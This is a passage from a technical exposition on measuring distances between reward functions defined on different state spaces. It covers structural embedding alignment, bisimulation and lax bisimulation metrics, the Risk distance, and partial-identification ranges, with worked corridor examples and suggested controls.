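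Schnaus and colleagues also compared solvers on a ten-class problem where the lowest-cost pairing was entirely correct. An entropic Gromov–Wasserstein solver got only 33.5% of the classes right, and another local method got 38%. Since the structure was sufficient to identify the correct pairing, these errors came from the search. On larger problems, the structure was less reliable and the search was harder. Accuracy was often high below 40 classes, but only on sets of classes that the researchers had used the true matching to select for similar structure in both models. Their own solver, whose running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, could prove that it had found the optimum only for problems of up to 40 classes. They also list symmetry among the obstacles.

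When an algorithm had to group the images into classes itself, the best accuracy on ten classes was 51%. Comparing two unlabelled state spaces is closer to this case, because nobody has sorted the states into matching groups.

Pairing by internal structure alone has worked best on text embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network called vec2vec to translate between the embeddings of two text models, using a million texts for each model and no text in common. The network is trained to produce translations that are hard to distinguish from real embeddings, to recover the original embedding when translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

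When vec2vec translated embeddings between text models built on different base networks, the translation was closest to the correct embedding, out of 8,192 candidates, for 82% to 100% of texts. A Gromov–Wasserstein solver scored about 0%, even though its task was easier because both sides contained embeddings of the same texts. But in a test of vec2vec with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, and the published figures come from the best of several runs. With 10,000 embeddings on one side instead of a million, accuracy fell to 1%. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the adversarial training with a linear map, which it fits by first guessing a small set of matching pairs.

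Images and captions are harder to pair. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, tested 21 combinations of an image model and a text model with five random seeds each, for a total of 105 fits. The training images and captions came from separate halves of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each fit, they measured the fraction of captions ranked above the correct one, which is 0.5 for random guessing, and counted the fit as failed if this fraction exceeded 0.05.

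| Method | True pairs used | Mean fraction ranked above the correct caption | Failed fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vec2vec | 0 | 0.478 | 105 of 105 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, then refinement | 0 | 0.467 | 103 of 105 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 0.146 | 68 of 105 |
| Pooled models | 0 | 0.010 | 0 of 105 |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 41,391 | 0.004 | 0 of 105 |

Wasserstein Procrustes alternates between matching items and finding the rotation that best maps one set of matched vectors onto the other. The pooled method does the same after combining the embeddings from all seven image models into one space and those from all three text models into another. Combining them requires no image-caption pairs, because all the image models embed the same images and all the text models embed the same texts. The combined spaces resemble each other more than any single image model resembles a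 single text model. For comparing rewards, the equivalent would be to apply several models of each robot's world to that robot's own recordings.

Yin and colleagues then tried matching radiology images to their captions, and molecules to their descriptions. Every alignment fitted without known pairs performed close to chance. A rotation fitted to the true pairs did much better, so a good alignment existed, but it scored worse on the matching objective than the nearly random ones. A better search would therefore not have helped. A low Gromov–Wasserstein cost between two state spaces could likewise come from a wrong pairing of states.

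Yin and colleagues found that checking whether a fit agrees with fits between other pairs of models detects failed fits better than the objective does. Given one failed and one successful fit on COCO, agreement identified the successful one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the objective.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map fully aligns image and language embeddings, and that larger models won't change this because the data causes it. The last row of the table shows that a linear map can still be good enough to find captions for ordinary photographs.

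*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes work that matched spoken words to written ones without paired examples. The matching worked well enough to recognise unseen recordings, though less accurately than with supervision. In the review's neuroscience example, regressions are fitted from speech and language embeddings to brain activity. Fitting them requires knowing which activity goes with which words, so they don't test matching by structure alone.

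### How many anchors are enough

Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, tested how much a few known pairs help. Methods without pairs gave nearly random results on their image and text models. With 500 known pairs, they described each image by its similarity to the 500 paired images and each caption by its similarity to the 500 paired captions. Both descriptions are lists of 500 comparable numbers, so ordinary optimal transport can match the remaining items. Training on this matching placed the correct caption among the top ten of 400 for 79% of images, compared with 60% when training on the 500 pairs alone. Adding a Gromov–Wasserstein term never improved the matching. On molecules and their descriptions, the same method reached 63%.

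The same idea works with states if we use distances to anchor states instead of similarities. In the corridor, one anchor is enough, because once we know that the two right ends correspond, we can describe every cell by its distance from the right end, which rules out the mirrored pairing. In the square room, one known corner reduces the eight pairings to two, and a second corner next to it leaves one. Embeddings probably need hundreds of anchors because their structures agree only roughly. Two accurate maps of one building should need only a few, but two models that robots learned from different cameras may need many more.

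## Pairing that uses the rewards themselves

The methods so far pair states without using the rewards. An older line of work in reinforcement learning treats two states as similar if an agent can collect similar rewards from them, and some of its distances work across two state spaces. Researchers have proved results about optimal values and policy transfer for these distances, but not for the coupled distance. However, a pairing based on rewards can hide the difference we want to measure between them.

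### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to each group of bisimilar states. In the corridor with a lamp that switches with probability 10% at each step, cell 3 with the lamp on and cell 3 with the lamp off are bisimilar under R₁. If the reward requires the lamp to be on, stepping right earns 0.9 on average when the lamp starts on and 0.1 when it starts off, so the two states aren't bisimilar. The agent moves in the same way under both rewards, so bisimilarity depends on the reward, unlike the version of the homomorphism test used earlier.

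An arbitrarily small change to one reward can break an exact match. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. A common form of it is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW(s, t, a) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and W(s, t, a) is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states after taking a in s and in t. To compute W, we couple the states that follow s with the states that follow t so that the average of d over the pairs is as small as possible. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, we start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until the values converge. W has to use this same d, since, as Zhu and colleagues point out, using another fixed distance gives a different result.

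The coupling in W is based on the rewards, since d measures only differences in present and future reward. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) makes this explicit for Markov chains, which have no actions. There, the metric is the smallest reward difference achievable by coupling whole paths in a way that respects the order of time, where each pairing of state x with state y contributes |r(x) − r(y)|.

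### From one decision process to two

One can apply this metric to two models by treating them as a single model with two disconnected parts. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) does this and defines the distance between two decision processes as the distance between their starting states. For the corridors, this means computing 9 × 9 = 81 distances, most of them between cells of the same corridor.

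The generalised bisimulation metric of Tao and colleagues, whose triangle inequality came up earlier, needs only the 4 × 5 = 20 distances between an old cell and a new one:

d(s, s') = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s', a)| + γW(s, s', a) ]

where s belongs to one model and s' to the other. We can compute it for the old reward R₁ and candidate A, the reward for arriving at the right end of the five-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9. Each action has only one outcome, so W is just the distance between the two cells that follow.

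In the first round, d is still 0 on the right-hand side, so only immediate rewards count. Stepping right earns a reward of 1 from old cells 3 and 4 and from new cells 4 and 5. The distance is 1 if a step right earns the reward in only one of the two models, and 0 otherwise.

The second round adds 0.9 times the first-round distance between the next cells. Stepping right from old cell 2 and new cell 2 earns nothing in either model but leads to old cell 3 and new cell 3, whose first-round distance was 1, so the second-round distance is 0.9. Stepping right from old cell 1 and new cell 4 earns 1 in the new model only and leads to another pair at distance 1, so the second-round distance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

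| After two rounds | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Old 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Old 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The zeros are exactly the pairs in the earlier merging map. The calculation recovers this map from the rewards, the dynamics and the action names, without taking it as an input.

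Tao and colleagues prove that the distances converge. After n rounds, each is at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ) below its limit, where R̄ is the largest difference in reward between the models over all pairs of states and all actions. In the corridors, R̄ is 1, so 66 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

| Limit | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 | 4.26 | 3.84 | 4.74 | 5.74 | 5.74 |
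| Old 2 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 3.45 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Old 3 | 6.16 | 5.74 | 5.26 | 3.11 | 4.74 |
| Old 4 | 6.16 | 5.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 2.80 |

Each new cell is still closest to its partner under the merging map, but none of the distances is 0. Even the two right ends are 2.80 apart, although an agent at either can earn 1 at every step. This is because the distance takes a maximum over actions. In a deterministic model, it equals the largest discounted sum of reward differences that any shared sequence of actions can produce. In the worst sequence from the two right ends, both agents move left for four steps, until both are in cell 1. They then move right for three steps to cell 4, which is the goal in the old corridor but not in the new one. After that they move back and forth between cells 3 and 4, which adds a difference of 1 every second step. The total is 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + … = 2.80.

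*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls the metric pessimistic because no sensible agent would behave that way. It proposes an on-policy version that follows one fixed policy instead of taking the maximum. Under the policy "always right", the on-policy distance between the two right ends is 0. The distance between the two cells numbered 1 is 0.81, which equals the difference between their returns of 8.1 and 7.29.

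### What Tao and colleagues prove

The main result is that optimal values can differ by no more than the distance:

|V₁*(s) − V₂*(s')| ≤ d(s, s')

where V* is the best expected return from a state. The proof computes the optimal values in rounds too, starting from 0 in both models. After each round, the gap between the values of s and s' is at most the largest total, over the actions, of the immediate difference in reward plus γ times the average gap between paired next states. If the gaps from the previous round were no larger than the distances from that round, the new gap is therefore no larger than the new distance.

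Three further properties correspond to those of a pseudometric. The distance is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality across three models. A pseudometric must also give 0 between an object and itself, but a state of one model is never identical to a state of another. In place of this, Tao and colleagues bound the distance between copies of the same state when the models share a state space:

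max over s of d(s, s) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · max over s and a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)| + γR̄/(1 − γ) · TV(s, a) ]

TV(s, a) is the total variation distance between the two models' next-state probabilities. The right-hand side is 0 if the models are identical, but the bound is loose otherwise. For the four-cell corridor with a dry floor and the same corridor with a wet floor, where a step right fails 10% of the time, the bound is 10, the largest distance possible.

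There is also a bound on policy transfer. Let f send each new state to an old one, and let the agent in the new model do whatever the old policy would do in f(s'). Then its regret in the new model, from any starting state, is at most

2/(1 − γ) · max over s' of d(f(s'), s') + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (the policy's largest regret in the old model)

The largest distance under the merging map is 4.26. For the optimal old policy, "always right", the bound is 2 × 4.26/0.1 ≈ 85. That policy's true regret is 0, and no policy can lose more than 10. Like EPIC's bound, this one has constants that are too large for it to be useful for predicting a loss.

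Estimating the distance can also take many samples. The paper's bound on how many samples are sufficient for each state and action grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. For the five-cell corridor, the bound is about 1.5 million samples per state and action to get within 0.5 of the true distance with 95% confidence.

### Experiments on policy transfer

Tao and colleagues tested the transfer bound on random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The true regret never exceeded the bound. An older measure of similarity between decision processes, which researchers had used to choose tasks for transfer, was often smaller than the regret, so it did not guarantee an upper limit on regret.

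Tao, Xu and You (2025) repeated these tests with a tighter version of the metric in a longer paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*. In every trial, twice the largest distance, without the factor 1/(1 − γ), also stayed above the regret, but they have not proved that it always does. For the corridors, this would give a limit of 8.5 instead of 85.

They also tried the metric on a real wireless network with three users: a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They built hundreds of simulations of the network from recorded data, trained an agent in each, and then ran the agents on the real network. Regret, measured as lost data throughput, rose roughly linearly with the distance between simulation and network. A simpler measure based on total variation showed the same trend less clearly. This is good evidence that the metric predicts how well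 a policy transfers, but weaker evidence about rewards on different state spaces, because the simulations used the same states and actions as the network data.

### Harmless changes still count

The metric uses raw rewards, so it is sensitive to potential shaping, a problem that canonicalisation solves for EPIC and STARC. For example, R₁ in the four-cell corridor and its shaped copy from the first section, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, order all policies identically. Yet the distance between each cell under R₁ and the same cell under the copy is between 9.5 and 9.9, because an agent that keeps moving back and forth collects a shaping term of about 1 in absolute value at every step. Candidate A, a reward in a different corridor, is much closer to R₁ than the shaped copy is.

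This is correct if the aim is to bound differences in optimal value, since shaping changes optimal values. To compare goals, we could first canonicalise and rescale each reward in its own model, for example with VAL, and then apply the metric to the results. The theorems would still hold, but they would apply to the values of the canonical rewards.

### The action names are an anchor

Both terms in the generalised metric compare the same action a in the two models. As in de Blanc's search, this requires a shared set of actions and assumes that each action's name means the same thing in both models.

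In the corridor example, the result depends heavily on this assumption. To compare whole models, we need to reduce the table of distances to one number. Visús and colleagues caution that adding or averaging the distances over all pairs may be inappropriate. They say that people typically use a distance between the two sets of states, such as the Hausdorff or Wasserstein distance. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any state in either model to its closest state in the other. It is 4.26 between R₁ and candidate A, and 10, the maximum, between R₁ and candidate B, which rewards the left end. An agent that keeps stepping left in the new corridor eventually earns 1 at every step under B, while the same steps earn nothing in the old corridor under R₁, wherever the agent starts.

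### Lax bisimulation

Fixed action names cause problems for other purposes. "Scalable methods" gives an example with two states whose optimal values are both 10K, where K is the reward per step. The agent earns K by choosing action a in one state and action b in the other. The bisimulation distance between the states is also 10K, as large as if one of them had an optimal value of 0.

Lax bisimulation lets any action match any other. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, first define a distance between state-action pairs. In the notation used above, it is

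δ((s, a), (s', a')) = |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s', a')| + γW

where W now compares the states that follow s under a with those that follow s' under a'. They then take the Hausdorff distance between the actions available in s and those available in s':

d(s, s') = max( max over a of min over a' of δ, max over a' of min over a of δ )

Two states are close if every action in either has a good match in the other. Taylor and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when a homomorphism that also preserves rewards maps both to the same state. The distance still bounds the difference in their optimal values, and it is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation metric.

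Their example is a cross-shaped world with a reward at its centre and four arms of six cells each. Going south in the northern arm is equivalent to going north in the southern one, so the 25 cells fall into about seven groups, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary metric can't form these groups. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) lists as one weakness of bisimulation metrics that they can't represent symmetries.

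For our question it is a strength. R₁ and R_left are the rewards for the right and left ends of the same four-cell corridor. If we match each cell with its mirror image and "right" with "left", matched actions earn equal rewards and lead to matched cells. All distances start at 0, so matched cells stay at distance 0 in every round, and the lax distance between the two goals is 0. Their EPIC distance was 0.82 and their STARC distance was 0.93.

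The same thing happens between corridors. The table gives the Hausdorff distance from R₁ to each candidate.

| Candidate | Actions keep their names | Any action can match any other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, right end | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| B, left end | 10 | 4.26 |
| C, next to right end | 9.00 | 4.74 |

With fixed action names, A is clearly the closest. If actions can be renamed, A and B tie exactly, because B in the five-cell corridor is A with the corridor reversed. C is still barely distinguishable, because an agent can't stand still at C's goal however the actions are renamed. The most favourable coupling of transitions did worse, since it put all three candidates at 0.259.

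Readers could easily miss the change because Tao and colleagues use the same name for both definitions. Their first paper assumes a shared action set and treats the lax version as an extension. Their longer paper makes the lax version the definition and presents this as a gain in generality and tightness, which it is for bounding optimal values. Taylor and colleagues mention a compromise in which prior knowledge restricts which actions may match. If "left" may match only "left", the results are the same as in the first column.

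### The Risk distance

Supervised learning has a similar construction. Mémoli and colleagues, the source of the gluing lemma in an earlier section, describe a learning problem by its inputs, its possible labels, a joint distribution η of inputs and labels, a loss function ℓ, and a set H of predictors to choose from. Their Risk distance between two problems is

smallest over κ and C of [ largest over (h, h') in C of E|ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ'(h'(x'), y')| ]

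Here κ is a coupling of the two data distributions, and the average is over pairs of labelled examples drawn from κ. C is a correspondence between the predictors, meaning a list of pairs in which every predictor from either problem appears at least once. Two problems are close if, for some choice of κ and C, matched predictors have similar losses on matched examples.

Mémoli and colleagues characterize the Risk distance as the largest pseudometric that satisfies two conditions. First, the distance must be 0 if one problem simulates another. This means that maps of inputs and labels carry the first problem's data distribution to the second's, and that every predictor in either problem has a counterpart with the same loss on corresponding examples. For instance, splitting one label into two that the loss treats as identical gives a simulation. Second, if two problems differ only in their loss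 functions, the distance between them must be no more than the average change in loss for the predictor most affected.

They prove that the lowest achievable expected losses of two problems differ by at most the Risk distance between them. They don't intend this distance for direct computation. Even deciding whether it is 0 for two finite problems is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their node names. They expect computing the exact value to be NP-hard.

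Like lax bisimulation, the Risk distance ignores a reversal of the goal. Suppose one data set labels scans with a shadow "ill" and scans without one "healthy", and in a second data set someone has swapped the labels on the same scans by mistake. The predictors are "always ill", "always healthy", "ill if there is a shadow" and "healthy if there is a shadow", and each error has a loss of 1. If we match each scan with itself, each label with the other label, and each predictor with its opposite, all the matched losses are equal. The distance is therefore 0, even though the perfect predictor for one data set is wrong about every scan in the other.

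### An analogue for rewards

We can carry the idea over to rewards by putting policies in place of predictors. This is an analogy, and Mémoli and colleagues prove nothing about it. One obstacle is that a predictor doesn't influence which examples it sees, whereas a policy influences which transitions occur. So instead of coupling transitions, we couple the random events that the agent can't control, such as its starting state and whether it slips. Let G(π, ω) be the return of policy π when the random events are ω. The analogue is then

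smallest over κ and C of [ largest over (π₁, π₂) in C of E|G₁(π₁, ω₁) − G₂(π₂, ω₂)| ]

where κ couples the random events of the two models and C is a correspondence between their policies.

If the agent always starts in cell 1, the corridors have no random events, so only the policies' expected returns matter. These returns fill the interval from 0 to 8.1 under R₁, 0 to 7.29 under A, 0 to 10 under B and 0 to 4.26 under C. The best correspondence matches policies with similar returns, and the distance is the gap between the upper ends of the intervals, which is 0.81 for A, 1.9 for B and 3.84 for C. This sensible-looking order reflects only how soon an agent in cell 1 can reach each goal and how often it can collect the reward there. If we rescale each reward so that returns run from 0 to 1, as a comparison of goals requires, all three distances become 0. The rescaled distance is also 0 for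 any two rewards in deterministic models with a fixed start, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

This correspondence allows too many policies to be matched. A stricter version would match an old policy only with its translation through a map from new states to old ones. Under the merging map with unchanged action names, B then gets a distance of 1, because "always right" earns the maximum under R₁ and nothing under B. But A also gets a distance of at least 0.47. A policy that steps right only 15% of the time in old cell 1 and always steps right elsewhere earns 64% of the maximum in the old corridor, while its translation earns 17% in the new one, where it has to get through two slow cells instead of one. The stricter version separates the two goals, but someone has to supply the map.

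### The circularity

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new reward for the five-cell corridor still expresses the old goal. The new reward is B, perhaps because a sensor was wired backwards. The developer computes the lax distance and gets 4.26, the same as for the correct reward. The calculation is correct, because the lax distance is based on the matching of cells and actions under which the rewards agree best, and here that matching reverses the corridor.

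When the rewards are used to choose the pairing, a low distance shows only that some pairing makes them agree. It can't show that the goal was preserved, because that depends on whether the rewards agree under the right pairing.

A high distance is more informative than a low one. The correct pairing leaves at least as much disagreement as the closest-fitting pairing, so if even the closest-fitting pairing leaves a large gap, the rewards differ. This holds only if the distance ignores changes that leave the goal the same. For example, the shaped copy of R₁ had the same goal as R₁ but was more than 9 away from it.

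How misleading a low value can be depends on the model. Lax bisimulation has to match the dynamics as well as the rewards, so an exact 0 is possible only between goals that a symmetry relates. The corridor's reversal is one such symmetry, and the empty square room has several. In an irregular building with many different rewards, an accidental match would be very unlikely, so a distance near 0 would be fairly strong evidence of a real one. But this inference relies on knowing that the building is irregular, which we can check without the rewards.

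### When the rewards should choose the pairing

The objection assumes that we want to know whether a goal survived, but people who study transfer usually want to know something else. Visús and colleagues call two tasks similar if knowledge of one speeds up learning of the other, and they point out that this kind of similarity may have nothing to do with the structure of the models.

Treating A and B alike is correct for that purpose. An agent that has learned "always right" under R₁ can get an optimal policy for B by swapping its two actions. The tasks are also equally hard to learn, since one is a renamed copy of the other. Someone relying on a metric that put B at the maximum distance would reject a good starting point.

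The circularity does no harm in transfer because the new reward defines success in the new task. If the pairing is bad, the transferred policy will earn little reward and someone will notice. But when we ask whether a goal was preserved, we are testing the new reward itself, and a policy can do well under that reward even if it is wrong.

| Quantity | What chooses the pairing | What a low value means |
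| --- | --- | --- |
| Coupled distance with a fixed pairing | A shared log, a map or other anchors | The rewards agree, provided that the pairing is right |
| Generalised bisimulation metric with fixed action names | Rewards and dynamics, given the action names | Optimal values are close, and a policy transfers without renaming its actions |
| Lax bisimulation metric | Rewards and dynamics | Optimal values are close, and a policy transfers if we rename its actions suitably |
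| Risk distance | Losses | The best achievable losses are close |
| Smallest coupled distance over all couplings | Reward values alone | The standardised rewards take similar values about equally often |

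## Testing whether the distance comes from the rewards or from the pairing

Suppose a colleague reports that a new reward for the five-cell corridor is at distance 0.259 from the old one. Under the order-preserving pairing, only candidate A is at that distance, and the two goals agree as well as their weights allow. Under a search over all couplings, all three candidates are at 0.259, including the one that rewards the wrong end. To interpret the distance, we need to know what the pairing assumed and how the distance changes without those assumptions.

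### List the anchors

| Way of pairing | What it holds fixed | Error it can hide | How the error would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared log | Both encodings describe the same moment | Clocks out of step | Shifting one record makes the two agree better |
| Map supplied by a person | Which old state each new state stands for | States merged wrongly | Possible steps become impossible ones |
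| De Blanc's search | Sensor and motor symbols | A symbol that has changed its meaning | Swapping symbols improves the fit |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | Distances inside each model | A mirror image | Several pairings have equal cost |
| Known matching pairs | Those pairs | One wrong pair | Leaving that pair out changes the rest |
| Bisimulation with fixed action names | Action names | An action with a new name | Swapping names makes the distance fall sharply |
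| Lax bisimulation | Dynamics and the scale of the rewards | A reversed goal | A reward for the opposite goal scores equally well |

We can check anchors against one another. Suppose we pair the corridors by cell order and action names, then measure how often paired cells have different sensor readings. The weights alone force a mismatch rate of 10%, as they did earlier. If someone has swapped the second robot's left and right sensors, the rate is 50%. If its motors are reversed as well, the rate is 10% again, because all the labels are consistent with the mirrored pairing. We can't detect that error from the models, so somebody has to watch which way the robot moves.

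Some pairings rest on an assumption that nobody chose. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) deals with matching households in an income survey to households in a spending survey, using the characteristics that both surveys record. Most such methods implicitly assume that income and spending are unrelated among households with the same characteristics, as Sims pointed out in 1972.

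The same thing happens if we pair corridor cells by sensor reading and fill in the rest at random. New cell 5 uses up 0.20 of old cell 4's weight, and the other 0.05 has to go to the three middle cells. Random filling gives a third of that 0.05 to new cell 4, which puts candidate C at distance 0.772 from the old reward. The sensor readings are compatible with any distance from 0.707 to 0.803, so reporting only 0.772 makes the result look more precise than it is.

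### Report a range

It is therefore better to report the lowest and highest distance over all couplings that satisfy the stated anchors. For many anchors, these are routine to calculate. The correlation ρ is the sum of κ(x, y)Z₁(x)Z₂(y) over all pairs, so it is linear in the coupling. The coverage distributions fix the row and column totals of κ, and an anchor such as "left pairs only with left" sets some entries to zero. Maximising ρ under these constraints gives the lowest distance, and minimising it gives the highest. Both are versions of the transportation problem, which *Optimal Transport in Economics* (Fahli and Galichon, 2026) describes as a linear program. For the corridors, the program has 8 × 10 = 80 unknowns, which a standard solver can handle immediately.

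With no anchors, sorting the two lists of values is enough to find the lowest and highest distances. Matching the lists in the same order gives the lowest, as before, and *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that matching them in opposite orders gives the highest.

The table shows the corridor's results as we remove anchors. "Cell order", the structural anchor, requires the pairing to keep the cells in sequence, starting from either end. "Sensor readings" requires readings to match as often as the weights allow.

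| Anchors kept | A, right end | B, left end | C, next to right end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell order, action names, sensor readings | 0.259 | 0.803 | 0.707 |
| Cell order, action names | 0.259 | 0.803 | 0.707 |
| Cell order | 0.259 or 0.803 | 0.259 or 0.803 | 0.707 or 0.803 |
| None | 0.259 to 0.803 | 0.259 to 0.803 | 0.259 to 0.803 |
| Sensor readings only | 0.259 | 0.803 | 0.707 to 0.803 |
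| Action names only | 0.259 to 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.596 to 0.803 |

Removing the sensor readings first changes nothing, because the action names also rule out the mirrored pairing. Removing the action names as well makes both directions possible, so A has two possible values. If the cell order is also removed, A can have any value between those two.

The third row contains separate values rather than intervals because a mixture of two ordered pairings isn't ordered. An equal mixture would give A a distance of 0.596, which no pairing that keeps the cells in sequence gives. An anchor that only forbids certain pairs always gives an interval, because a mixture of two permitted couplings is also permitted.

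The last two rows show that different rewards need different anchors. Sensor readings alone are enough for A and B, whose goals are at the ends, but not for C, whose goal is in a cell that looks like its neighbours. Action names alone are not enough for A, but they are enough for B, because an agent enters old cell 4 only by stepping right and new cell 1 only by stepping left.

We can also be certain of a ranking without being certain of the distances. If we use only action names, C is at least as close to the old reward as B is under every permitted coupling. If we use only sensor readings, A is always closer to the old reward than C is.

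A reader can often check the ends of a reported range without repeating the search. With action names fixed, C and the old reward can both be 1 only when the new transition is a step right into cell 4. That transition has probability 0.10, so t is at most 0.10 and C's distance is at least 0.596. Linear programming duality, which Fahli and Galichon explain for the transportation problem, guarantees that some argument of this kind gives the exact limit. They also note that the extreme solutions are sparse. Here each solution uses at most 8 + 10 − 1 = 17 pairs, so a person can read them all, and an absurd pair suggests an anchor that the list should have included.

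A set of anchors can also be impossible to satisfy. Mémoli and colleagues point out that the independent coupling always exists, so without anchors there is always a result to report. But if the right ends of the corridors have different weights, no coupling can match sensor readings exactly. Either the weights or the anchor must then change, and the report should explain the choice.

### The same problem in statistics

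Statisticians call this partial identification, when the data narrow a quantity to a set of values without determining it. The standard example is a medical trial. Each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so researchers learn how outcomes are distributed in each group but never see both outcomes for one patient. Any quantity that depends on how the two outcomes are paired could therefore take a range of values, one for each coupling of the two distributions. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) treats this as a special case of combining data sets that record different variables. Two rewards on different state spaces also fit that description.

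*Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a shared variable can help. One example has two types of patient. In the first type, treated patients have outcomes near 1 and untreated patients have outcomes near −1. In the second type, this is reversed. Over all patients, the treated and untreated outcomes have identical distributions, so the average squared difference between a patient's two outcomes could be as low as 0. If the coupling has to pair patients of the same type, that average is at least 4. Each outcome has a variance of 1.25, so the lower limit on the coupled distance rises from 0, where the two outcomes would be identical, to √(4/(4 × 1.25)) = 0.89, where they are nearly opposite.

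Exact matching on a shared variable is difficult when the variable is continuous, since two sensor readings are rarely equal. Lin and colleagues instead penalize the mismatch. They prove that as the penalty grows, the lower limit rises steadily from its value without the variable towards its value under exact matching. So a penalty that is too weak makes the range wider than necessary but never excludes the right answer, provided the variable means the same thing on both sides.

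The analogy with the medical model holds only when a correct pairing exists. Each patient has a definite pair of outcomes, even though nobody can observe both, and two models of the same corridor also have a correct pairing. Two robots in different buildings may not have one. In that case, the range shows which values a set of assumptions allows, but none of them is the true value.

### Recompute under each relabelling

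A solver may return only one of several equally good pairings, so we also need to look for the others. We can find some of them by relabelling either model, which means renaming its states, and the actions in each state, one-to-one so that every transition probability stays the same. The resulting pairing fits the dynamics as well as the original.

The four-cell corridor has only two relabellings, the identity and the reversal, because the agent can stand still only in the end cells. A's distance is 0.259 under the identity and 0.803 under the reversal.

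For each relabelling that changes the distance, the report should name an anchor that rules it out, such as the action names in the corridor. If no anchor does, the report should list all the distances instead of averaging them. For example, suppose we compare a reward for one corner of an empty 10 by 10 room with itself. The distance is 0 under two of the room's eight relabellings and 0.711 under the other six, so the average, 0.533, isn't the distance under any of them.

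Some relabellings are harmless, such as reversing the corridor when the reward is for standing at either end. The imitation experiments of Fickinger and colleagues included both harmless and harmful relabellings. In their maze, every policy that preserved the distances in an optimal policy was itself optimal, so the ambiguity didn't matter. For the walker, the ambiguity mattered because it left open whether to move forward or backward.

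Near-symmetries also count if we can't distinguish them from exact ones using the data. Suppose a step right slips 2% of the time and a step left never does. The reversal is then no longer an exact relabelling. But if we estimate each probability from 50 recorded steps, there is a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance that the record contains no slip, in which case the estimated model is symmetric. In a large model we can't list every relabelling, but we can try the likely ones, such as reflecting the space, swapping left and right limbs, or swapping two identical doors.

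### Run controls

A control applies the whole method to a case where we know the correct answer. One useful control shuffles the new reward's values across states at random and repeats the comparison. Another reverses the sign of the new reward. The table shows the results of both for candidate A.

| Old reward compared with | Order-preserving pairing | Best coupling for each reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
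| A | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| A with its goal moved to another cell | 0.707 to 0.803 | 0.259 |
| A with its sign reversed | 0.966 | 0.596 |

Under the fixed pairing, moving the goal to any of the other four cells makes the distance much larger, so the 0.259 depends on where the goal is. But there are only five cells, so a goal placed at random would give the same distance one time in five. The same result in a larger model would be stronger evidence.

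The free search gives a distance of 0.259 wherever we put the goal, because its result depends only on how often each reward value occurs. Any method that gives shuffled rewards the same distance as the real ones isn't measuring agreement between goals.

The shuffle has to produce plausible rewards. If a reward depends only on the arriving state, we should shuffle states, because shuffling individual transitions gives irregular rewards that are easy to tell from the original. For the same reason, if a reward rises smoothly towards a goal, moving the goal and rebuilding the slope is better than scattering the values. We should also shuffle before canonicalisation, so that the shuffled reward goes through the same steps as the real one.

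Reversing the sign of one reward is a less informative test. Under a fixed coupling, the squared distances before and after the reversal always add up to 1, so the test can only reveal a programming error. When the method searches for a coupling, we should repeat the search for the reversed reward. If a reward is 1 on half of the transitions and −1 on the other half, an unrestricted search gives both the reward and its negative a distance of 0 from the original, which shows that the distance comes from the pairing.

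In the corridor, the free search appears to pass this control, because the reversed reward gets a distance of 0.596 against 0.259. But the search still gives candidate B a distance of 0.259. A penalty for the right end isn't the same as a reward for the left end, so this control can't replace the relabelling test.

The remaining control compares a reward with itself through the pairing. We translate the old reward's transitions into the new model and back, then measure the distance between the original and the result. For the order-preserving pairing, this distance is 0.316, as we found earlier by composing couplings. A distance of about that size between two rewards could therefore come entirely from blurring.

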